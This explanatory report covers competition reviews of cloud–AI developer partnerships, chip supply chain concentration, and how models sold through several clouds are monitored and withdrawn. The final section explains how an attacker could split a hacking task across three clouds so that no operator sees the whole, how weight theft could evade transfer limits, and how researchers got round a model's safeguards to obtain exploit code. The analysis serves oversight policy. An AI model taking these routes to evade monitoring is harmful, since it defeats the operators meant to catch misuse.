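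The CMA began investigating on 8 December because Microsoft's part in these events suggested that it might have gained control over OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's employees and executives also put pressure on the board, and Microsoft had only an indirect say in who joined the new one.

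Microsoft's influence was clearer in ordinary business, where its hold over OpenAI's compute made it harder for OpenAI to sell its technology and to work with some companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration didn't go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product using OpenAI's API. Much of the detail is blacked out in the published decision, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft blocked the collaboration.

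OpenAI changed its account during the CMA's inquiry. It first said that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. In September 2024, it described levers that Microsoft could use over five critical inputs and gave examples of their use. OpenAI was probably seeking more freedom from Microsoft by then, so it had an interest in stressing these levers. But Microsoft also admitted that it had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019.

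There was also good evidence that OpenAI could act against Microsoft's wishes. It raised money from new investors and made a deal with Apple. In August 2023 it launched a business version of ChatGPT that Microsoft said targeted its existing customers. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI, but that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy.

The CMA gave particular weight to changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute. The companies had announced them on 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision. OpenAI needed more compute anyway, so the inquiry may not have caused the changes. But the CMA might have found the case harder to close under the old terms.

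The CMA did not review the influence that Microsoft admitted having because it had missed the time limit. In 2019 it saw no reason to investigate, because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. When Microsoft told it about the larger 2023 investment, the CMA again declined, reasoning that Microsoft had probably had influence since 2019 and that nothing had changed. A partnership that starts small and grows can therefore escape review, because it can look too unimportant to investigate until the time limit has passed.

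The CMA opened its formal inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics suspected the government's pressure on regulators to support economic growth had affected the result. The inquiry's one-day length is weak evidence for this, because the CMA had already been collecting documents for over a year.

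The decision applies only to the partnership as it stood in March 2025. It doesn't settle how the CMA would treat the 27% stake that Microsoft received in OpenAI's new company seven months later. The CMA also said that closing the case was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns. It had worried that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models in cloud services and office software.

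### The two Anthropic inquiries

The CMA closed the Amazon case because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied 25% in the UK. It did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, but said that Amazon's right to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, together with its role as supplier and seller, could contribute to a finding that it did.

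Google had a similar right to be consulted, and the CMA examined it more closely. Other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Google had no voting rights and no board seat. Anthropic also bought compute from Amazon, sold Claude through several channels and raised money from various investors. The CMA read many internal documents and found that most contact between Google and Anthropic was technical. It found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests, and concluded that Google had no material influence over Anthropic.

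Outsiders could hardly have reached that conclusion from public information. Google's consultation right was in a private side letter that the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of the rights in that letter only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Did the investor have influence? | Why the CMA closed the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Not decided | Anthropic was too small in the UK |
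| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | Google had gained no control; Anthropic's UK turnover was also too low |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | A high degree of material influence | Microsoft had not moved from influence to control |

Anthropic is probably now large enough to meet the CMA's £70 million threshold. At the exchange rate the CMA used, that was about $88 million, or 2% of Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2025. But the CMA would need a new deal to review, and it would have to show that the deal gave the investor influence it didn't have before. Anthropic's commitments to buy from Amazon and Google are also far larger than in 2024, so the finding about Google may be out of date. These commitments tend to make Anthropic less independent, although having more suppliers and a stock market listing should have made it more so.

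### UK action on the cloud market

A regulator can address a cloud provider's position in its own market without proving that the provider controls a developer it has invested in. After investigating cloud services, the CMA's inquiry group recommended in July 2025 that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on how they behave.

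Kirkwood reports a finding that Microsoft charged more for its ordinary business software when customers got it through AWS or Google Cloud than through Azure. If a company paid $100 for the software on Azure and $120 on AWS (both figures are invented), AWS would have to charge $20 less than Azure for the rest of the bill to match Azure's total. This is more direct evidence of an obstacle to competition than anything the CMA published about the AI partnerships, but it has nothing to do with owning shares in a developer.

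On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board accepted voluntary promises from AWS and Microsoft on fees and connections between clouds, instead of following the recommendation. The promises include direct links between the two companies' data centres and common standards for connecting AI agents to their clouds. The CMA planned to review progress after six months.

The Balanced Economy, a non-profit organisation, complained that promises of this kind tend to be "overly general and difficult to enforce". These promises also deal only with customers who use or want to use several clouds, and don't cover what a cloud provider charges a developer for compute or what it may do with the developer's information.

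At the same time, the CMA announced a strategic market status investigation of Microsoft's business software. It covers office programs, operating systems, databases and related security services, and the AI assistants that Microsoft builds into workplace tools. An assistant that comes with software a company already uses has an advantage over one the company must buy separately from OpenAI or Anthropic. The CMA gave a provisional view in October 2026, but it can impose rules only after a final decision to designate Microsoft. The investigation was due to take nine months from May, so that decision should come by about February 2027.

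### The EU's gatekeeper decision

The EU has gone further in treating AI as a source of power in the cloud market. Its Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. AWS and Azure don't meet the law's numerical thresholds, but the European Commission can also designate a service after an investigation. It opened investigations into both in November 2025.

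On 25 June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon and Microsoft should be gatekeepers for their cloud services, AWS and Azure. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their size, their established customers and the cost of leaving them. It adds that their AI tools and partnerships "have become a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that AWS and Azure seem to keep much of the new demand that AI creates.

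The CMA had seen less evidence of this in January 2025, when it provisionally found that access to AI models might influence the choice of cloud in future but was not yet a strong reason for it. Both findings could be right, because businesses used AI much more by mid-2026 and the two authorities studied different markets. But the Commission's press release contains no figures, so outsiders can't check how often customers chose a cloud because of AI.

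AWS and Azure both sold GPT and Claude by June 2026, so neither developer's models gave customers much reason to prefer one of these clouds over the other. The models could still be a reason to avoid a smaller European provider that sold neither. Microsoft complains that the EU is ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud, which is not part of the case. Google's growth and its catalogue of models partly support that complaint, although Google is still third in the market.

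The final decision is taking longer than planned. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reported in early October that the Commission planned to adopt a draft decision in November. On 30 November it still had not done so, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. Two people with direct knowledge of the matter expected a decision within weeks.

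The companies would then have six months to comply. Gatekeepers face limits on favouring their own products and must let customers move data and connect to other services. The two people with knowledge of the matter said AWS and Azure would also face new conditions but gave no details. A limit on self-preference might matter to a developer if, for example, a cloud placed its own models above Claude in its catalogue. None of the duties CNA lists would regulate the price Anthropic pays for compute.

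AWS says that cloud competition in Europe is healthy and that the EU's rules overlap. The point about overlap has some merit, since the separate Data Act will already end switching fees.

### US agencies in 2026

The United States has no general law like the Digital Markets Act, so its agencies have to bring a case against a particular merger or practice. Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department is publicly known to have brought a competition case over any of the partnerships. According to Kirkwood, the FTC under President Biden opened an investigation of Microsoft that includes how the company ties its business software to its cloud. The agency continued the investigation under Andrew Ferguson, but no charges have become public.

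Ferguson, who objected to the staff report's section on competition, has since warned of monopolies in the inputs that AI developers need. His warning was not a finding that a monopoly exists, and he did not mention cloud services in it.

### Evidence that would show harm

Current contracts would answer most of the remaining questions about control. The most useful terms to see would be any vetoes that come with Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and any right to stop a developer from working with a competitor. Authorities would also need to know how often investors use these rights, because a threat to withhold compute could work even if no contract mentions it.

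An authority could test whether providers favour their partners by comparing orders for compute. It would need each order's date, size, chip type, price and delivery date. If a provider's partner waited two months while an independent developer waited six for a similar order, the provider would have to explain the difference. According to the FTC, one provider wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. That shows a shortage but not favouritism, because the start-ups couldn't commit to long contracts, and any supplier might prefer customers who could.

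Misuse of information would be harder to prove. An authority would need to know who inside the cloud company saw a partner's figures and whether the same people then worked on a competing model. One company's internal documents mentioned the risk of a cloud provider "cloning" its partner's research, but this does not show that any provider did so.

A competition authority could use the end of Microsoft's exclusive deal with OpenAI to measure what exclusivity cost customers. Until April 2026, Azure was the only cloud that could sell OpenAI's frontier models to most businesses, while several clouds already sold Claude. The authority could compare the discounts that large customers received on GPT and Claude before and after the change. If the average discount on GPT through Azure rose by ten percentage points and the discount on Claude by four, the end of exclusivity might explain the six-point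 difference. The comparison would have to allow for new models, which also change prices. Companies keep these discounts secret, but the FTC and the CMA can require companies to disclose them.

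## Can new suppliers break into the chip supply chain?

Contracts between clouds and developers can change quickly. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote theirs three times in fifteen months. The group of companies that make AI chips changes more slowly, because a new supplier needs a factory, scarce machines, and a product that works about as well as the leader's. New suppliers are growing at several stages of the supply chain, but the current leaders will probably produce most of the extra output through 2027.

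### The leaders at each stage

Market research firms measure market share by revenue for most stages of the supply chain. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) report the research firm TrendForce's estimates for contract chip factories. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI processor. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

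Revenue is a poor measure for AI chips because Google and Amazon have kept most of theirs rather than selling them. *AI Chip Sales*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, instead measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. These figures are based on chip specifications, and real performance also depends on memory, networks and software. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* ranks chip designers in the same unit.

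| Stage | Leaders and their shares | What the shares measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML 100% | EUV machines only |
| Fabrication, all chips | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Contract manufacturing revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
| Fabrication, advanced chips | TSMC about 90% | Production on the most advanced processes, 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
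| Advanced packaging | TSMC leads, but no comparable figure | – |
| AI chip design | Nvidia 65.6%, Google 21.6%, AMD 5.0%, Amazon 4.9% | Computing power shipped by five designers, fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Installed AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle 71% together | Computing power owned, end of 2025 |

TSMC's share of all chips is lower than its share of advanced ones because the wider market includes older, simpler chips for products such as cars. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has almost caught up with Samsung in that wider market, but its share there is a poor measure of its ability to make frontier AI chips.

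TSMC joins processors to memory with its own process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, according to one Epoch AI estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts their share at 80–85% after TSMC expanded, which still left little for other companies.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners of AI compute increased their combined share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total and Chinese companies just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But owners rent out much of their compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI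 owned very little hardware but may have used slightly more compute than Google DeepMind, though the margins of error overlap.

### Measuring concentration in AI chips

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index that Du used for model inference, the sum of squared percentage shares, can also measure the designers' shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share | Share squared |
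|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6% | 4,303 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 8 |
| Total | 4,515,000 | 100% | 4,827 |

A score of about 4,800 is far above the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

However, Google and Amazon mostly kept their chips that quarter, so a company buying chips for its own data centre had mainly three suppliers to choose from. Excluding Google and Amazon, Nvidia's share rises to 89%, AMD's to 7% and Huawei's to 4%, and the index to about 8,000.

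The result changes again if we measure the market for chip manufacturing instead of chip design. TSMC makes the processors for all four American designers, which together shipped 97% of the computing power. Even if TSMC made none of Huawei's chips, the index would be about 9,400.

All three scores describe the same chips. The lowest suits a developer that rents compute and can use a TPU or Trainium in another company's data centre, while 8,000 is closer to the situation of a small cloud provider buying hardware. The 9,400 score is the relevant one for the risk that an earthquake or a war stops production in Taiwan.

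### How TPUs and Trainium compete with Nvidia

Nvidia's processors developed from graphics chips and can run many kinds of program. Most of an AI model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, so Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium devote much of their area to grids of multipliers that pass results directly to their neighbours. This reduces how often the chips need to access memory but makes them less convenient for unusual calculations. Nvidia has added similar units to its chips, so the designs differ in degree rather than in kind.

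Software is a bigger obstacle for a developer that wants to switch. Engineers write most of a model in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and that code moves fairly easily. Kernels are harder to move. These short programs do the heaviest calculations, and engineers tune them to the memory and timing of one chip. Kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, do not run on a TPU or on Trainium. Engineers also have to rework the code that divides a model among thousands of chips, because each chip family connects its chips differently. They then have to check that small differences in rounding haven't made the model's answers worse.

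Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU. Broadcom turns it into a physical layout and places the orders with TSMC, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, develops Trainium with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, Epoch AI also reports.

The main attraction of a new supplier is price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Nvidia also has to fund research and software from that difference, but it leaves a lot of room for a cheaper rival. Google still pays Broadcom a margin on each TPU.

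Google is well ahead of the other clouds in chips. Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud says its TPU business is more than twice the size of the next-largest cloud company's chip business (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*). Shipment figures support his claim. Google delivered more than four times as much computing power as Amazon in late 2025, although Epoch AI is least confident about its Amazon estimate. Google only began selling TPU systems to outside data centres, in direct competition with Nvidia, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tunguz (2026).

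### What Anthropic's orders show

Anthropic is the best test of whether custom chips can replace Nvidia's, because it has committed more money to TPUs than to any other chip. A developer can build frontier models without depending mainly on Nvidia.

New suppliers would find it harder to fill orders this large. OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If Anthropic's machines needed as much power as OpenAI's for the same computing work, its 1.19 million H100-equivalents drew about 1.3 gigawatts. Amazon has since promised Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts, nearly four times as much.

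At the same ratio, 5 gigawatts would power about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. At its late-2025 pace, Amazon would need more than five years to ship that many using only Trainium. OpenAI's 2 gigawatts of Trainium would add two years. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the true total is probably higher. Amazon therefore has to expand production several times over, and it needs the same factories as Nvidia.

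Suppose TSMC can package 100 wafers of AI chips a month, of which Nvidia gets 60 and Google 20 (invented figures). Anthropic then moves a large order from Nvidia to Google's TPUs, so Google needs 30. TSMC can supply the extra 10 only by giving another customer 10 fewer. Anthropic gets a better price and depends less on Nvidia, but the total supply of chips does not increase.

Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* cites The Information's sources as saying that TSMC turned down requests for more production from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which wanted more TPUs for Google.

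Some of the money that buyers save by avoiding Nvidia may also go to memory makers. HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025. TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise 121% in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Samsung's HBM Memory Prices to More Than Double in 2027* (2026). If nothing else changed, that would make the components about 80% more expensive, whichever company designed the chip. Part of the rise reflects a move to newer, faster memory.

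### Who got the scarce parts, and who waited

Packaging was the tightest part of the chip supply chain in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four big American designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output and left smaller designers very little. As TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main limit.

US export controls partly determined who got high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new restrictions largely closed that market. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75% by the end of 2025.

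In 2026 the processors themselves became scarcer. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving to the same TSMC process, N3, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). The article cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. The four designers used only about 12% of advanced production in 2025, but that total covers several processes and includes many phone and computer chips.

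Phone makers are giving up some of this capacity. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones could instead make about 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips or 1.5 million TPUs. Phone and laptop buyers also pay more for ordinary memory, because HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory does. Apple has reportedly lobbied the Trump administration for permission to use memory from CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer.

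Suppliers have rationed the remaining supply through long contracts and higher prices. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 large customers for at least half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*, an article mainly about storage memory. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, and even for the EUV machines in them, which a start-up can't offer to do.

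TSMC is considering a 20% price rise for CoWoS, and customers that want more wafers than their original allocation may pay up to 25% more, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. TSMC has not confirmed either figure. The surcharge would favour buyers that forecast their needs correctly two years ago or can easily afford to pay more.

### Machines and factories

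ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028, which would bring capacity to 69% above its 2026 level. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the expansion won't meet demand in either year. ASML broke ground on a major new site in September 2026 and will finish the first phase in 2029.

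A second supplier of EUV machines looks very unlikely before the 2030s, because a newcomer would have to invent a competitive machine before it could start building a factory. Upgrades to machines that chipmakers already own will ease the shortage sooner.

Samsung and Intel are better placed in fabrication because they already have advanced factories. They also have a good opportunity because TSMC is short of capacity. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in early 2026 that its most advanced lines could meet only about a third of demand. But a designer moving a chip from TSMC to another factory has to redo the layout for different manufacturing rules, make test chips, and wait while the factory raises its yield, the share of chips that work. Two to three years is a reasonable guess for a large order. Elon Musk's planned Terafab would take longer because the factory still has to be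 built.

SMIC increased its revenue by 20% in one quarter, but export rules keep EUV machines out of China. Chinese chipmakers are buying many older ASML machines, and China accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter. Those machines can make fairly advanced chips, but doing so takes extra steps, costs more and usually lowers yields. SMIC can reduce Chinese developers' dependence on TSMC much sooner than it can offer an American cloud an alternative.

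### Memory and packaging

Samsung raised its share of the HBM market from 15% to 33% in a year and expects further gains from HBM4, the newest generation. That makes it hard to believe what SK Hynix told investors, according to The Tribune's *Samsung narrows SK hynix HBM lead as HBM4 shipments accelerate*, that its advantages in HBM "cannot be replicated in a short period of time". However, Samsung was already one of the world's largest memory makers, so it had factories and customers to start from.

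Micron, also an established supplier, is limited mainly by factory capacity. *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중* (Kim, 2026) reports that Micron has brought forward the first shipments from a new plant in Taiwan from late 2027 to mid-2027. Its packaging site in Singapore should add HBM capacity slightly earlier.

CXMT is the only real newcomer. It had 9% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes HBM, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that CXMT's planned second plant in Beijing would bring it close to Samsung's output of memory wafers. CXMT has also made small quantities of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, though many observers had thought US sanctions would prevent this. But its yields are low,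 and Chinese chips that use the memory will not appear until 2027 at the earliest, according to Segye Ilbo's *삼성 약진에 中 CXMT 진출… HBM시장 요동*.

Packaging is probably the easiest physical stage to enter. Intel is promoting its own method, EMIB, and Taiwanese firms such as ASE and Powertech have begun to take orders that TSMC can't handle, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC talebe yetişemiyor*. GlobalFoundries will make interposers, the wired bases that connect processor and memory, for TSMC in the United States. It signed the $2 billion contract in October 2026 and expects to increase production in the first half of 2028. The deal adds a factory to the supply chain, but GlobalFoundries will be supplying TSMC rather than competing with it.

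TSMC's own expansion is much larger. It could package about 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025 and over 106,000 in 2026. Industry estimates put its 2027 target at 227,000 a month. If the expansion succeeds, it could end the packaging shortage without reducing TSMC's dominance. Testing may then delay deliveries, because Nvidia's Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long to test as its Hopper chips did.

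### New chip designers and clouds

A company can design an AI chip in two or three years if it hires experienced engineers and a partner such as Broadcom, but winning outside customers takes longer. Google had used TPUs for over a decade before it began delivering them to other companies' data centres. Huawei has progressed faster inside China, where it overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI chips by rated computing power, helped by a pause in Nvidia's official exports.

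Specialist clouds can enter the fastest. CoreWeave supplies both OpenAI and Meta, and Microsoft rents some compute from specialist clouds and rents it out again, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. SpaceX became one of Anthropic's main suppliers within about a year. These companies give developers more places to rent compute, but most of them rely mainly on Nvidia chips. The five largest chip owners still increased their share through 2025 as these companies grew, though SpaceX's expansion came later and may change that.

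### Signs that the bottleneck is easing

The dates in this table are rough estimates for when a new supplier could make a noticeable difference to the world's supply.

| Stage | Most likely challengers | Earliest large effect | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | None yet for EUV | 2030s | A chipmaker uses another company's EUV machines in volume production |
| Fabrication | Samsung, Intel | 2028–2029 | Either makes a main Nvidia, Google or Amazon processor in volume |
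| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT | 2028 or later, mostly in China | Chinese AI chips ship in volume with its HBM |
| Advanced packaging | Intel, ASE | 2027–2028 | Leading AI chips ship in volume without CoWoS |
| AI chip design | Google, Amazon | Already under way | Nvidia cuts prices while its rivals' shipments grow |
| AI cloud | CoreWeave, SpaceX | Already under way | The five largest owners' share of compute falls |

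A change would show up in prices sooner than in most market shares. When supply catches up, the premium Anthropic pays for short-term compute should shrink, HBM prices should stop rising, and TSMC should accept extra orders without a surcharge. If prices fall while shipments keep growing, supply has probably improved, but if shipments fall too, customers have probably just stopped ordering.

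## Can models sold through several clouds still be monitored and withdrawn?

A developer can withdraw a model from every cloud in one evening. Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models. Monitoring is harder, because a model sold through three clouds has several operators, and each sees only the requests sent to its own service. AWS doesn't pass those requests on to the developer.

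### Who monitors each service

The company that runs a service receives every request, so it can most easily spot a customer using the model to write malicious software. On Amazon Bedrock, that company is AWS. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated tools that look for breaches of AWS's terms or the model developer's. If the tools find one, AWS may email the customer to ask about it. If the customer has broken the rules or doesn't reply, AWS can suspend its access to one model or to all of Bedrock.

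Anthropic receives the requests when it runs the service itself, as it does with Claude Platform on AWS and Claude on Azure. AWS and Microsoft still control customers' accounts and billing for those services, so either Anthropic or the cloud provider could probably cut a customer off.

| Hosting option | Who runs it | Who stores requests | Who checks for misuse | Who can suspend a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
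| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for up to 30 days with Fable models; nobody with Opus 4.8 | AWS | AWS |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for up to 30 days, but only flagged requests | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic | Probably Anthropic | Probably either company |
| Claude on Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic, unless the customer has zero retention | Probably Anthropic | Probably either company |
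| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | Probably Microsoft |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google's version | Google | Probably Google | Probably Google | Probably Google |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic's version | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic | Probably Anthropic | Probably either company |
| OpenAI models on Google Cloud | Google | Probably Google | Probably Google | Probably Google |

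"Probably" here means the claim is inferred from who runs the service. An operator could hand the checking to someone else, as Anthropic has done with AWS.

A careful attacker could exploit this division by asking Claude on Bedrock to describe how a bank's software works, Claude on Google's service to look for flaws in it, and Claude on Azure to write a program that uses one of the flaws. Each request could pass for ordinary security work, and AWS, Google and Anthropic would each have a record of only one step. Even if AWS warned Anthropic about the customer, Anthropic couldn't read the Bedrock requests to help it find related ones in its own records.

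### Why customers and developers disagree about records

Many businesses want zero data retention, meaning the service discards each request after answering it. A law firm, for example, may have promised its clients that no outsider will keep their documents. A stored copy can leak, a reviewer may read it, and a court can order the company to hand it over.

A developer can do some of its monitoring without storing anything. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check a conversation as it happens and block requests that look harmful. But they can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps, or a new jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that gets round the model's safeguards. When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can search past requests to see who else has used it, but only if it has kept those requests.

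In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic gave a similar reason for keeping Fable 5 customer data for 30 days. It said that keeping the data helps it study and respond to jailbreaks, although the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". The policy covers all use of Mythos-class models, Anthropic's term for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. It applies on Anthropic's own service and on other companies' platforms, according to the launch announcement quoted in the online discussion *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos and future*.

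At first, Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS send their data to Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would keep the requests and answers for 30 days and that people might review them. With every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed inside AWS's boundary, and many companies had chosen Bedrock for that reason. A critic at Securosis wrote that AWS had turned from a neutral broker into "a passthrough", but accepted that the records might help catch new attacks.

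AWS no longer shares requests to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with Anthropic. Under the current rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps them for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. A customer has to agree to this in its settings before it can use the models. If the customer has chosen zero retention, Bedrock returns an error. A customer can allow storage for one project and forbid it everywhere else.

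If a customer lets AWS send requests to other regions when the customer's own region is busy, AWS stores the records in whichever region handled the request. This may surprise companies that need their data to stay in one country.

AWS applies a lighter rule to OpenAI's models on Bedrock. It keeps only the requests that a classifier flags, again for up to 30 days, and some customers can get an exemption. If a company sends a million requests a month and the classifier flags one in a thousand, AWS keeps 1,000 if the requests go to GPT, but would keep all million if they went to Fable. This exposes much less of the customer's business, but if the classifier misses an attack, AWS keeps no record of it, even though investigators would need one most in that case.

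AWS and Anthropic are trying to satisfy both sides with their Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme. Eligible customers have zero retention until 31 December 2026. After that AWS will store their requests too, but it plans to let them use their own storage and hold the encryption keys while automated tools check the records. AWS said the aim is to keep the data in a cloud environment that the customer controls. This looks like a sensible compromise for a hospital or a bank but would be a poor one for a customer that might delete the evidence, so whether the programme works depends largely on which customers AWS and Anthropic admit.

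The present arrangement addresses the main complaint about privacy, but it moves monitoring from the company that built the model to a company that sells it. Amazon earns money from each customer it might suspend, but it also owns part of Anthropic, so a scandal over misuse would cost it money.

Anthropic relies more on choosing customers in advance for Mythos 5.2, its most dangerous model. The company's verification programme also covers organisations that use the model on Bedrock, so Anthropic decides which of them get access and AWS monitors how they use it.

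### More copies of the weights

A provider that runs a model needs a copy of its weights. It can encrypt the stored copy, but ordinary chips need the weights decrypted to run the model. Someone who controls the machines, the software that loads the weights or the encryption keys might therefore be able to access the weights. Each additional cloud has its own administrators, repair staff, software and suppliers, and an attacker needs only one weak point among them.

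If each of three clouds had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would lose them would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. These figures are invented, and the real increase in risk may be smaller because Anthropic already trains Claude on machines at AWS and Google, so copies of the weights were there before either company sold access to the model.

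Providers can make theft of a model slow and easy to notice by limiting traffic out of the machines. The hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte weights fills 1,000 gigabytes, while a typical answer is a few kilobytes of text. At a limit of 10 megabytes per second, copying the whole model takes about 28 hours, and a steady flow of that size should set off an alarm. But someone who can change the limit or carry away a storage drive can avoid this defence.

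Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own security commitments. Anthropic had committed to protecting the weights of its strongest models against corporate espionage teams. Google, Amazon and Microsoft host the weights, and Habryka doubted that Anthropic could keep a determined team at one of those companies out of their employer's machines. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else, without exception. He declined to discuss particular partnerships, so outsiders can't check much of his answer.

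Deliberate theft by one of these companies seems unlikely, because Amazon and Google would risk the value of their shares in Anthropic, and all three would frighten their other customers. A spy or bribed employee inside one of them is a more realistic danger, and Habryka's point about who controls the machines applies to that person too.

Theft also matters for withdrawal. Anthropic can ask AWS to switch off a model, but it can't recall a stolen copy.

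### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. As with the later 5.2 versions, the two shared one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. The government learned of their report.

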